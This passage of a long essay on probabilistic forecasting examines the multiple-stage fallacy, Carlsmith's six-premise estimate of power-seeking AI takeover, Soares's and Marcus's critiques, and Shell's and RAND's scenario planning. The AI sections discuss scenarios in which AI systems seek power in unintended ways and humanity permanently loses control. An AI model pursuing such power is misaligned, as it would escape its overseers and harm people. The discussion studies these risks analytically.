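The case doesn't prove that Silver's total of 1.6% was too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, concedes that his low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people, and puts the probable error in the last two stages. If the right probability for those two stages together was 74%, Silver's total was still right provided that the right probability for the first four together was about 2%, instead of the 6% he gave them. The comparison with the markets is also imperfect, because by then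 traders knew how Trump had won, while Silver could only have imagined that he had.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the word "fallacy" doesn't distinguish specific mistakes in using the method from the method itself. The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so only the specific mistakes can be fallacies. One reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who remembered the best forecasters breaking questions down this way all the time. Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method is therefore too strong, though his list of mistakes is useful.

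The mistakes are also hard to avoid. The example Yudkowsky called "egregious" was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, which Kaufman had divided into about 30 ways to fail. Kaufman disputed the criticism, but another reader partly defended it. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that someone would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, which would also lower most of the remaining chances of failure. It is hard to revise 30 numbers for every such explanation.

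### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to apply the method to AI takeover. Carlsmith argued that if six premises all held by 2070, they would lead to an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power.

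| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
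| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These numbers are out of date. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without revising the premises one by one. The original numbers are still useful for studying how he reached them and what happened when others checked them.

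Carlsmith called the probabilities unstable and named most of their weaknesses. Using low figures for every premise gave a total of about 1%, and using high figures gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He treated 5% as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for routes like that. He admitted that the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, but thought very precise ones could artificially exclude relevant cases.

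Carlsmith also worried that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so that splitting an argument into more premises would lower the final estimate. To check this, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original estimate. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he had long been thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

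Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He also criticised the form of the argument, because anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near one half, so the result for *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

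Carlsmith had also restated the argument in positive terms, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and reached about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares replied that this changed nothing, because catastrophe still required every step to go wrong, so one step going right was enough for survival. A real test, he argued, would make survival depend on several things all going right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He used these numbers to show how much the result depends on which outcome has to pass through all the stages, and did not offer them as his own estimates.

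Carlsmith replied in the same exchange that some claims really do have many parts. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should have a tiny probability. An argument should be divided into as many steps as it really has and no more. If a common cause links the steps, it should become a step itself. If Trump's chances depended on whether he was a very good campaigner, Silver should have estimated the probability that he was. Carlsmith also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy problem with less than 20 years to prepare. That seems right, but it weakens the example more than the request behind it. Someone who has reached a low probability of disaster by multiplying the probabilities of its steps should estimate the probability of survival the same way and see whether the two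 add up to 100%.

The claim that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the number of steps is harder to defend. Soares also filled in the six-premise version, giving 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which makes 69%. When the number of steps doubled, his answer fell by only eight percentage points and Carlsmith's hardly changed. Soares's estimate is about thirteen times Carlsmith's, and two premises account for more than a factor of five of that difference: how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of control.

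Their disagreement about the second is factual. Soares expected few AI systems to be capable of a trillion dollars of damage yet incapable of taking full control, and he expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had wasted the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. But he said he was considering changing his estimate for that premise, because he might have underrated the link between a huge disaster and total loss of control. Raising it from 40% to 80% and leaving the rest alone would have brought his total to 10%. Even if neither total deserves much trust, breaking the estimates into steps helped identify the two questions that accounted for most of the difference.

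### Marcus's objection to *AI 2027*

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), brought both the psychology and the arithmetic to bear on Kokotajlo and colleagues' story. He wrote that it reminded him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid stories and are poor at estimating probabilities from them. He called the plot a "house of improbable longshots". To show how improbable, he supposed that it depended on eight conditions, each with a 5% chance, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent:

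0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 1 in 26 billion. In the "race" ending, human-like creatures bred by the AI have replaced people. Marcus concluded that the chance of this happening within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

The comparison with Linda is fair as a warning. *AI 2027* has the causal links and concrete detail that misled people in the experiments, and its disclaimers may not undo their effect. But Marcus offers no evidence of how its readers judged it, and becoming more worried about AI after reading it is not an example of the fallacy. The comparison also has no bearing on whether the outcome is likely, because a vivid story can make people believe something true.

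The calculation is much weaker. Marcus called his figures generous, but he multiplied them as if the conditions were independent, and his result is so low almost entirely because of that assumption. Eight conditions with a 5% chance each can have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 5%, depending on how they are connected. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI progress is extremely fast, in which case each condition has a 90% chance. Otherwise, each has a chance of about half a percent. Each condition is still about 5% likely overall, but the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or 2.2%, more than 500 million times Marcus's figure. The conditions in *AI 2027* are connected, since AI that is excellent at research would help to produce the later breakthroughs.

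Marcus also doesn't distinguish between a step that never happens and one that happens late. He writes that the whole scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen, but also that if capable research agents arrive late, everything after them moves back. A delay makes the scenario's dates wrong, but its ending could still happen later. Marcus himself "highly" doubted that AGI would arrive in three years and would not promise that it wouldn't arrive in ten.

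Kokotajlo and colleagues had partly answered the objection in their introduction, where they accepted that being concrete and quantitative meant depicting only one of many possible futures. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the story because it won't come true exactly as told, but it doesn't answer Marcus's complaint that they put no probabilities on the individual longshots or on the alternatives. Only an estimate of the other routes would show how many of those futures lead to the same outcome.

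The existence of other futures can count against the story as well. Answering other critics in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest, at an illustrative 30% each. Each is more likely not to happen, so each stays out of a story made of likely events. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A story with no shocks has a 34% chance on these numbers, and one with all three, which a reader named Yitzi had written as an alternative, has about 3%. (The shocks are probably connected, since a war over Taiwan could easily crash the market, so 66% is likely to be too high.)

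Max Harms argues in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step invites the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go smoothly because no particular mishap is likely. For *AI 2027* this mainly affects the dates, which is one reason the team's median year was later than the year in its story. A shock that only delays AI by two years leaves a takeover as likely as before, unless people use that time well.

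### When a low number counts against the conclusion

A low joint probability is a good reason not to prepare only for one exact story. A government that guarded only against China stealing a model in the year and way that *AI 2027* describes would be relying on many guesses all being right.

A story's low probability is a reason to doubt the outcome only if the other routes to it are improbable too. Sometimes they clearly are, because every step on the list is necessary. Shell's planners once discredited a comfortable forecast by showing that it needed three miracles at once. For AI takeover, it is most useful to look for a step that many routes share. In the earlier example, six stories had a 3% chance each and the unlisted routes had 5%, for a total of 23%. If a reader becomes certain that one of the stories won't happen, the total falls to about 21% (20 points out of the 97 that remain).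 But if all the routes, including the unlisted ones, depend on AI systems having aims that nobody intended and nobody corrects, evidence about that step can change the total much more. If the reader had put that step at 50%, and new research lowers it to 10% while nothing else changes, the probability of every route falls to a fifth of what it was and the total falls from 23% to 4.6%.

A sceptic therefore gains most by showing that a step shared by many stories is unlikely. Likewise, people who support a high estimate of takeover by pointing to many different stories need to check how many of them depend on the same doubtful assumption, because evidence against it would make all of those less likely.

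## What scenario planning achieved at Shell and other firms

The three miracles come from Wack (1985), *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Pierre Wack, by then retired, described how his team had prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis. It became the founding story of scenario planning in business, in which planners imagined a crisis, the crisis came, and Shell was readier for it than other oil companies. Much of this account holds up, but Wack was writing about his own work twelve years after the crisis, and a former colleague and several historians have since gone back to the documents and found a more mixed record.

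### Scenarios that nobody could use

In 1965 Shell introduced a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which planned six years ahead and assumed that the world would go on much as before. Oil projects take longer than that to pay off, so the company also ordered longer-range studies. One of them, on the year 2000, concluded that the industry could not keep expanding and that power over prices would pass from buyers to sellers. Shell then had a dozen of its largest companies and divisions look 15 years ahead, and they reached a similar conclusion, that spare production capacity would soon run out and the Gulf states would have the power and good reasons to limit supply.

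By Wack's own account, then, Shell had its main insight before it decided to try scenario planning in 1971. (The historian Jenny Andersson would give the method more of the credit for that insight. Her *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) counts an exercise that Shell's planners joined in 1967, at Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, as the company's first scenarios.) The planners still had to get managers to act on the insight, and the first set of scenarios didn't do that.

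There were four scenarios. In the first, which the planners took almost unchanged from the old system, nothing surprising happened. In the second, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax take, which slowed the economy and the demand for oil. In the third, the economy grew half as fast as in the first, and in the fourth, oil lost business to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not think of a way to use them.

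Wack didn't believe these people were afraid of uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million looking for oil that might not be there. But for those decisions they had geological theory, surveys, and experience of similar rocks to judge by. The scenarios only showed that the future might go several ways, which they already knew.

### Looking for what was already certain

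The planners responded by looking for predetermined elements, Shell's term for developments already under way whose consequences have not yet appeared. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen also knows that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream some days later.

To find the equivalent for oil, the planners went through the producing countries one by one and asked what each government would want. In all of the 1971 scenarios, Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink. An Iranian government that saw this coming would stop trying to increase output and try to raise the price instead, and Wack adds that Shell would have done the same in its place. The oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but that would earn its government far more than it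 could usefully spend. Unlike oil left in the ground, money left in the bank would lose value to inflation.

They then sorted the exporters by how much oil they had and how much money they could absorb. The countries with the most oil had little reason to pump it faster, and those that badly needed money didn't have enough oil. So no exporter was both able and willing to supply the oil that the forecasts Shell was using required.

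This part of the work is an argument about incentives with no storytelling, and someone could accept or reject it without having read a scenario.

### The three miracles

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies failed around 1975, when the companies were due to renegotiate the Tehran agreement, which set how much they paid the producing governments. Private companies then solved the problem in one A scenario, governments solved it in another, and nobody did in the third, so there was an energy crisis. In the B family there was somehow enough energy. The planners included it largely to show managers what they would have to believe to expect business as usual.

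In B1, about ten years of slow growth prevented a shortage. That looked unlikely in 1972 because a boom was beginning and governments would have fought slow growth to protect jobs. In B2, producers and consumers all acted with great foresight, and Wack calls it "a totally artificial construct". In B3, a very large supply of oil kept growth going. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it needed three very unlikely things to happen at once.

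The first miracle was in exploration. Shell's own exploration staff gave each oil province, taken alone, a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985, but they saw only a very small chance that all the provinces would do so. Wack doesn't say how many provinces they considered. If there were five, and success in one had no bearing on success in another, the chance would be:

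0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about 1 in 400. The provinces were probably not independent, since better surveying methods would have helped everywhere, and an enormous find in one could have made up for a failure elsewhere. Still, however the provinces were connected, the chance of success in all of them could not exceed 30%. B3 also needed 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa, and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.

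The second miracle required every major producer to run down its reserves to suit its customers, even producers that had no use for the money. The third was that there would be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand. In earlier crises there had always been spare oil to call on, but in B3 there would be none.

Shell's planners applied the conjunction rule, which people usually use against dramatic stories, to an uneventful forecast. The forecast was a smoothly rising line on a chart, which doesn't look like a story with many steps, and nobody had asked what had to happen for the line to keep rising. It is fair to ask the same question of someone who finds *AI 2027* too eventful to believe and expects something quieter. The quieter future may well need fewer things to go right, but the only way to tell is to list them.

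However, refuting B3 made the A family more likely only because the planners had also rejected B1 and B2, for weaker reasons. Slow growth did arrive in the mid-1970s, after the oil shock.

### The crisis comes early

The presentation impressed top management, who decided to use scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. The planners then presented the A and B scenarios to the next level of managers, at unusually long meetings that the audience seemed to enjoy. Over the following months, the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's "critical decision centers" were acting on the scenarios, which Wack called a shock.

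In 1973 the team therefore dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain, with only its date, its size and people's reactions in doubt. For managers who still hoped for more time, it wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that they could work out how much they would regret preparing too soon. Scenario planning avoids saying what is probable, but its most famous success came after Shell's planners had come close to making a forecast. Wack had already described the A family as the most likely outcome, and he now wrote of the disruption that "we knew it would happen".

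The disruption came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in the A family of scenarios. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the Gulf producers raised their prices, and the Arab states cut production and embargoed countries they regarded as enemies. The planners had expected the disruption to follow from the producers' economic interests, at a scheduled negotiation. "If any managers were not fully convinced," Wack writes, "the events of October soon made them believers," but the same events convinced managers at every other oil company.

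Oil prices rose much higher than Shell's planners had imagined. The economist Michael Jefferson, who joined the scenario team in January 1974, went back through the original scenario books and gives several of the figures in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson 2022). A Shell study of January 1971, which used subjective probabilities, allowed for no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the highest price in any scenario in the book for the 1973 planning cycle was $6.15. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira gives a lower figure for what the planners generally expected, in an article in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (Bösch and Graf 2014). The official price of Gulf crude rose to $11.65 in January 1974.

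| Source of the estimate | Dollars a barrel |
|---|---|
| Shell's study of January 1971, upper limit | 2.75 by 1975, 3.50 by 1985 |
| Shell's "Energy Crisis" scenario, January 1973 | 6.15 |
| Shell's planners, according to Madureira | About 5 by 1975, 7 or 8 by 1985 |
| Actual price in 1975 | Between 10 and 12 |

So the scenarios had the direction right and the size badly wrong. This was an improvement on other experts, some of whom expected between $3 and $4.50 in 1985, in 1971 prices. It still mattered, because the effect of the shock on growth and inflation depended on its size. Wack says that the 1973 work led Shell to prepare for a much worse downturn than it otherwise would have. Jefferson remembers finding the estimates of growth and inflation that were circulating in January 1974 too optimistic, and saying so. (He also remembers having given Shell's chairman a figure of $10 to $12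 before any of this, which would make it the best forecast of the lot, but he was recalling it some fifty years later.)

Accounts differ on who named the scenarios "the rapids", and when. Wack pictured Shell in 1973 as a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and wrote that his team charted a course through "the rapids". According to Jefferson, a colleague named Gareth Price coined the term, and it first appeared in the scenario book of October 1974, a year after the crisis began. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, also date it to 1974. The magazine strategy+business has Wack coining it in 1975. The dating matters mainly because Wack presented the image as something managers had in mind beforehand. It suggests that his account mixes what the team foresaw with what it worked out afterwards.

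### Others who saw it coming

Madureira's best example of someone outside Shell who anticipated the oil shock is James Akins, the director of fuels and energy at the US State Department. Akins spoke fluent Arabic and knew the Middle Eastern governments well. He relied on recent history and his own contacts rather than scenarios. He noticed that inflation and a falling dollar were making it less attractive to sell oil, that some producers were earning more than they could absorb, and that more of the Arab ruling class wanted to conserve their oil. He concluded that producing more oil no longer served Arab interests. Like Shell's planners, he expected a price of about $5 a barrel by 1975, which was much too low.

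Akins published his warning, *The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here*, in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973. Few people in the State Department supported him, and fewer in the White House.

Madureira thinks Akins and the Shell team succeeded because they combined facts about economics, politics and the oil business that other organisations kept apart. The CIA had all the relevant specialists but divided them among separate offices, and a Senate inquiry later blamed this division for the agency's failure to foresee the war and the price rise. If this explanation is right, Shell benefited from having a few people look at the whole problem, and writing scenarios was one way to make that happen.

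Other oil companies also saw a shortage ahead. Andersson mentions a study in which BP predicted that OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, would restrict supply. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, notes that other companies were warning governments too. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving member of Shell's scenario team and think highly of its work, but they know of "no solid examples" of Shell foreseeing events better than its competitors did, and they describe the usual story about the 1970s oil crises as "mythology".

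Well-informed people missed the shock. The economist Morris Adelman, a leading authority on oil, predicted in a 1972 book that prices would decline for a long time, because he expected producers to start competing again. Others assumed that exporters needed the income too much ever to cut production. They overlooked the possibility that a producer could earn more by selling less oil, which is what happened.

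### Money made and lost

Shell (2024) puts the gains from the 1973 scenarios in the billions of dollars, because they led the company to sell refineries and other plant or not to replace them. That fits the planners' advice to the refining and marketing business to prepare for slow growth. It also fits the experience of Jefferson, who thinks scenarios affected Shell's decisions mostly by curbing unjustified enthusiasm for heavy investment. He gives examples from his own work, such as persuading the chemicals planners that a refilling of stocks was not a real recovery. But the figure in the billions depends on a guess about what Shell would have built without the scenarios.

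The scenarios also contributed to at least one expensive mistake. The planners who wrote the 1971 scenarios thought that higher oil prices would increase the use of coal and nuclear power, and in the fourth scenario these supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which had designed a new kind of gas-cooled reactor. Shell concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and in 1981 its partner, Gulf, bought it out. Jimmy Davidson, who had been Shell's head of planning, later said that the work of his scenario planners had "resulted directly" in the company's investments in coal and nuclear. Some people at Shell had warned in 1971 that nuclear plants took a very long time to build. An assessment that credits the scenarios with Shell's decision not to build some refineries should also count the reactor investment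 against them.

Strategy+business argues that Shell might have avoided some very costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s if it had used its scenarios better, and that most companies have trouble turning scenarios into decisions.

People often cite a second success alongside 1973. When war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, other oil companies built up their stocks. According to the *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus in 1981, before a glut developed and prices collapsed. This was a good decision, and planners had by then written several scenarios of hard times, including one by Shell Europe from November 1979 in which prices rose sharply and then fell. But the magazine doesn't explain how any particular scenario led to the sale, and Jefferson, who worked on the Shell Europe scenario, says that Wack and Ted Newland, who led the scenario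 work together, were too slow to prepare for a fall in prices.

### After the 1970s

Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios at Shell between 1971 and 2013, many of them updates. During the 1980s Shell's top managers largely ignored them. Some people blame the planners for not listening to executives' concerns, and others think the scenarios contained too much about the state of the world and too little about oil. The company came close to shutting down the whole scenario operation at least three times.

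Some of the scenarios from this period were good. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, report a 1984 scenario called Next Wave in which oil fell to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. Prices did collapse in 1986. They also credit the team with anticipating European integration and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but admit that it underrated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation, and the new scale of terrorism.

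That list is hard to evaluate. With several scenarios in a set and dozens of rounds, some were bound to resemble what happened, and a fair count would include all those that didn't. The count also depends on how generously one reads the scenarios. Cornelius and colleagues describe the Soviet scenario as one in which Eastern Europe opened up gradually because it needed technology and consumer goods. The planners had questioned how long the Soviet Union would last, which many people in 1982 had not, but their scenario described a gradual opening rather than a collapse.

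Jefferson's account of Iran shows how a team can have the right idea and not use it. In March 1976 he came to think that opposition to the Shah would eventually bring him down, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. Two years later a scenario book briefly mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The Shah fell in early 1979 and oil prices rose steeply. Wack and Newland, whom Jefferson calls "incorrigible optimists", had taken too little notice of the danger. Jefferson was settling an old argument, and he admits that his idea was only a hunch.

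The record since 2000 is similar. Shell built an elaborate model of world energy for its long-term scenarios of 2007. Wilkinson and Kupers count at least three major events within the next few years that did not fit it: the financial crisis of 2008, the American boom in shale gas, and Germany's decision to speed up its move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Millett (2011) points out in *Thinking long-term* that the two scenarios Shell published in 2008, Scramble and Blueprints, also missed that year's record oil prices, the recession, and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

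But the team had already used the model to work out how a deep recession would affect energy, and it presented new scenarios to Shell's executives within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Millett says that a private scenario called Recession & Recovery influenced the company's decisions in 2009 and 2010. This is a real benefit, though it came from reacting quickly after the collapse.

In July 2020, *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* (Hiar, 2020) reported that Shell had lost nearly half its market value since January and that its scenario team seemed to have missed the threat of a pandemic entirely. Shell's chief executive, Ben van Beurden, answered that a pandemic had been "very clearly in our risk matrix", but that the economic effects were always going to be hard to judge. An entry in a risk matrix is much less detailed than a scenario. It's hard to fault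 Shell severely when hardly any other company was ready, but if its scenarios missed the pandemic too, they gave it no advantage in this case.

The usual defence is that accuracy was never the aim. A speaker in a Shell video says the worst temptation in scenario planning is to think "that it's about the future", when it is about present decisions. Kupers told Hiar that scenarios let executives practise dealing with the unexpected, so it didn't matter whether the team had seen the virus coming. This defence has some merit, but if it is right, Shell's supporters can't also cite the oil shock as evidence that scenarios work. They would need to show that Shell's executives handled surprises better than executives at other firms.

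### Scenarios that served to persuade

Historians have also questioned whether the scenarios were meant only to help Shell understand the future. Andersson, who studied Wack's papers at Oxford, argues that Shell used them to influence its managers, Western governments and the public. By the late 1960s the big oil companies were losing their old position. Producing countries claimed the oil as their own, consumers resented the prices, and governments were considering regulation. Andersson finds that Shell's scenarios repeatedly contrast a harmonious world that runs on markets with a world of decline in which governments interfere. She also quotes a 1979 planning paper about finding out where Shell could overcome resistance to industrial projects and getting involved early enough to win people over.

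Turnbull traces one case through the British archives. In May 1973 Shell's planners finished a report, known informally as the Pink Book, on how the oil market might affect the world economy. They recommended that consuming countries save energy and develop alternatives, partly to show producers that their customers had other options. Turnbull thinks Shell gave this advice, even though it sold oil, because it wanted to avoid a crisis in which the governments of both producing and consuming countries might take over its business. Former oil-company employees and others on loan then brought the scenario method into Edward Heath's government, along with the idea that a free market would conserve energy best.

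Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, where Wack and Newland decided to frustrate Shell's senior executives for four or five days, until the tension broke and the executives became more open to changing their minds.

None of this makes Shell's 1972 analysis wrong. Shell wanted governments to believe a shortage was coming, and one came. But an author's interests can affect which futures a set of scenarios includes, which is harder to notice than a bad prediction. Anna Zalik, an environmental scholar whom Hiar interviewed, points out that Shell's scenarios don't include public ownership of the oil industry. In Sky, the scenario Shell published in 2018, the world reaches net-zero emissions in 2070, two decades later than many countries were aiming for. Two or three carefully chosen stories can make readers feel that they have considered every possibility. The same caution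 applies to AI scenarios, whose authors often work for AI companies or campaign about AI risk. *AI 2040: Plan A* at least states openly that it is a recommendation.

### Why Shell's success proves little

Even if Shell came through the 1970s better than its rivals, we could credit the scenarios only if we knew how it would have done without them. The best substitute is a comparison with similar companies that didn't use scenarios.

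Nobody has a comparison group of similar companies that didn't use scenarios. Seven large companies dominated the international oil trade at the time. If scenarios had no effect and luck decided which company did best, Shell would still have had a one in seven chance of coming first. The other companies had also had some contact with the method, since Andersson notes that the world's largest multinationals took part in Kahn's corporate scenario project. And Shell differed from them in other ways. Wack himself says that it was more decentralised than the other large oil companies, which let it adjust faster. He credits this partly to the scenarios, but Shell had been decentralised long before it used them.

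People also tend to hear more about the successes than the failures. Wack remarks that many companies try scenarios, find that managers can't use them, and give up. Those companies don't publish their experience in the *Harvard Business Review*. Even if a hundred firms had tried the method and it had helped none of them, a few would still have planned for the right crisis by chance.

Shell could have made a better comparison between its own decision centres, since about a third of them acted on the 1972 scenarios and the rest didn't. If the first group had done clearly better after October 1973, that would be some evidence that the scenarios helped, though the managers who acted on them may have been better managers anyway. No account of the period gives the results for the two groups.

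The historian Bretton Fosbrook goes further, doubting that the scenarios really affected Shell's operations and attributing the story largely to business schools and to Wack and his admirers, who promoted his reputation afterwards. Turnbull applauds the scepticism but disagrees with the conclusion, because Wack's papers show that his forecasts did influence the company. I agree with Turnbull, given Davidson's remark about the nuclear investment and Jefferson's examples of expansion plans that he helped to stop. Scenarios changed some decisions at Shell, but the evidence can't settle whether the changes were good on balance. On whether the scenarios led to better decisions, Wilkinson and Kupers answer "yes" for the narrower ones, on a single project or country, and "only indirectly" for the global ones that made Shell famous.

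### Experiments and surveys

Scenario planning is also popular outside Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 65% of companies expected to use it in 2011. Its use had surged after the attacks of September 2001. They also cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which found that organised "strategic foresight" helped firms notice change, interpret and respond to it, influence others, and learn. A company's own people can easily believe in such benefits, and a survey of this kind can't show whether a firm without such a programme would have done as well.

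Experiments can isolate the effect of scenarios, because the researcher decides who gets them. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Paul Schoemaker (1993) reported experiments in which business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities, such as a future price or sales figure. They tended to give wider ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker saw this as one bias correcting another. People are usually too sure of their estimates, but they also find detailed stories more believable than they should, so a few contrasting stories can persuade them that more things are possible.

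The experiments measured confidence, and lower confidence is an improvement only for people who had too much of it. If a manager's ranges are meant to contain the right answer nine times out of ten but do so only five times, wider ranges will help, but if they already contain it nine times out of ten, widening them only makes the estimates vaguer. After a scenario exercise, Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, which shows that scenarios can loosen people's estimates too far.

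Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, compared scenario planning with more traditional planning tools in an experiment with 252 management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. The full process also improved the quality of the students' decisions. This is better evidence than anything from Shell that the method itself has an effect. But the students were working on an exercise, so the experiment couldn't show whether their decisions would have made money.

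In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked experts to judge long-term investments, in freight transport among other things, before and after considering them in a scenario. The experts became neither more nor less confident on average, which differs from Schoemaker's result with students. But they rated an investment higher if it would be useful in the scenario and lower if it would be useless there. Those who worked through several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments, which would be easier to adapt later.

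The effect of a single scenario is the more worrying of these findings. The experts had learned only what the scenario would be like, not that it was likely, and it still changed what they wanted to build. Someone who plans for AI with only *AI 2027* in mind may be influenced in the same way, for instance by favouring measures against model theft over measures that would help in a slower, less dramatic future. Using several scenarios seems to counteract this by making people look for options that work in more than one. Flexible options usually have drawbacks, however, and the study can't show whether the benefits would have outweighed them.

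Only one of these studies followed firms for long enough to look at profit. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018), in *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance*, assessed in 2008 how well large companies' foresight practices matched their needs, and then looked at how the companies were doing in 2015. The firms they had rated as well prepared were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200% more. (If the average firm made a profit of 12%, for example, a profit 33% higher would be 16%.)

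The researchers assessed the firms' foresight seven years before measuring the results, so the firms' later success can't have influenced the assessment. But nobody assigned the companies to good or bad foresight. A company that is well run, growing, and able to pay for a foresight team would probably have done better than average without one. Foresight also covers much more than scenarios, including the routine monitoring of new technologies and competitors, so even if foresight caused the 33%, it can't be credited to scenario planning.

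## What scenarios and war games achieved at RAND and in the armed forces

Armed forces rehearsed wars in games long before any oil company used scenarios. Parts of the record at RAND and in the armed forces are easier to check than Shell's, because researchers at RAND and the Hudson Institute published predictions with dates, and some of the wars that officers had rehearsed later broke out. A game or scenario can predict events correctly, expose a weakness in a plan, or change a decision, but doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others. In the Vietnam games of 1964, for example, players found a serious weakness in American plans, but the government went ahead anyway, and later events showed that the players were right.

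### Kahn's invented crises

When Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s, no two nuclear powers had ever fought each other, so he invented cases to study. He would start from a political crisis, have one government make a threat or a mistake, and follow the consequences step by step. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) he defended such stories as a substitute for history and as a way of forcing analysts to deal with details they would otherwise skip. For example, an analyst writing about the second day of a war has to decide who would still have the authority to negotiate after a missile had destroyed the capital, a detail that a general theory of deterrence can leave out.

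In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn arranged the possible stages of a crisis as a ladder with 44 rungs, nearly half of them below the first use of a nuclear weapon. Nobody can score these scenarios as predictions, because the wars in them never happened. They were useful only when they drew attention to situations nobody had planned for, and it is hard to say how often they did.

### RAND's political games

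In a game, other people decide how the opponents respond, so the story can go somewhere that a lone author controlling every side would not have taken it. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) describes a kind of game that RAND's Social Science Division had developed over the previous five years. Players acted for the governments of different countries. Umpires ruled on whether a government could do what its player proposed, and introduced events outside anyone's control, such as the death of a leader.

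Goldhamer and Speier thought the games were useful for educating the players, testing a strategy before it was used, and finding questions that needed more research. They did not list predicting what governments would do as a benefit. They also listed several variants in form and content that nobody had yet tried properly. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture to the Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) said that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games, although the advanced service schools had already begun to experiment with them.

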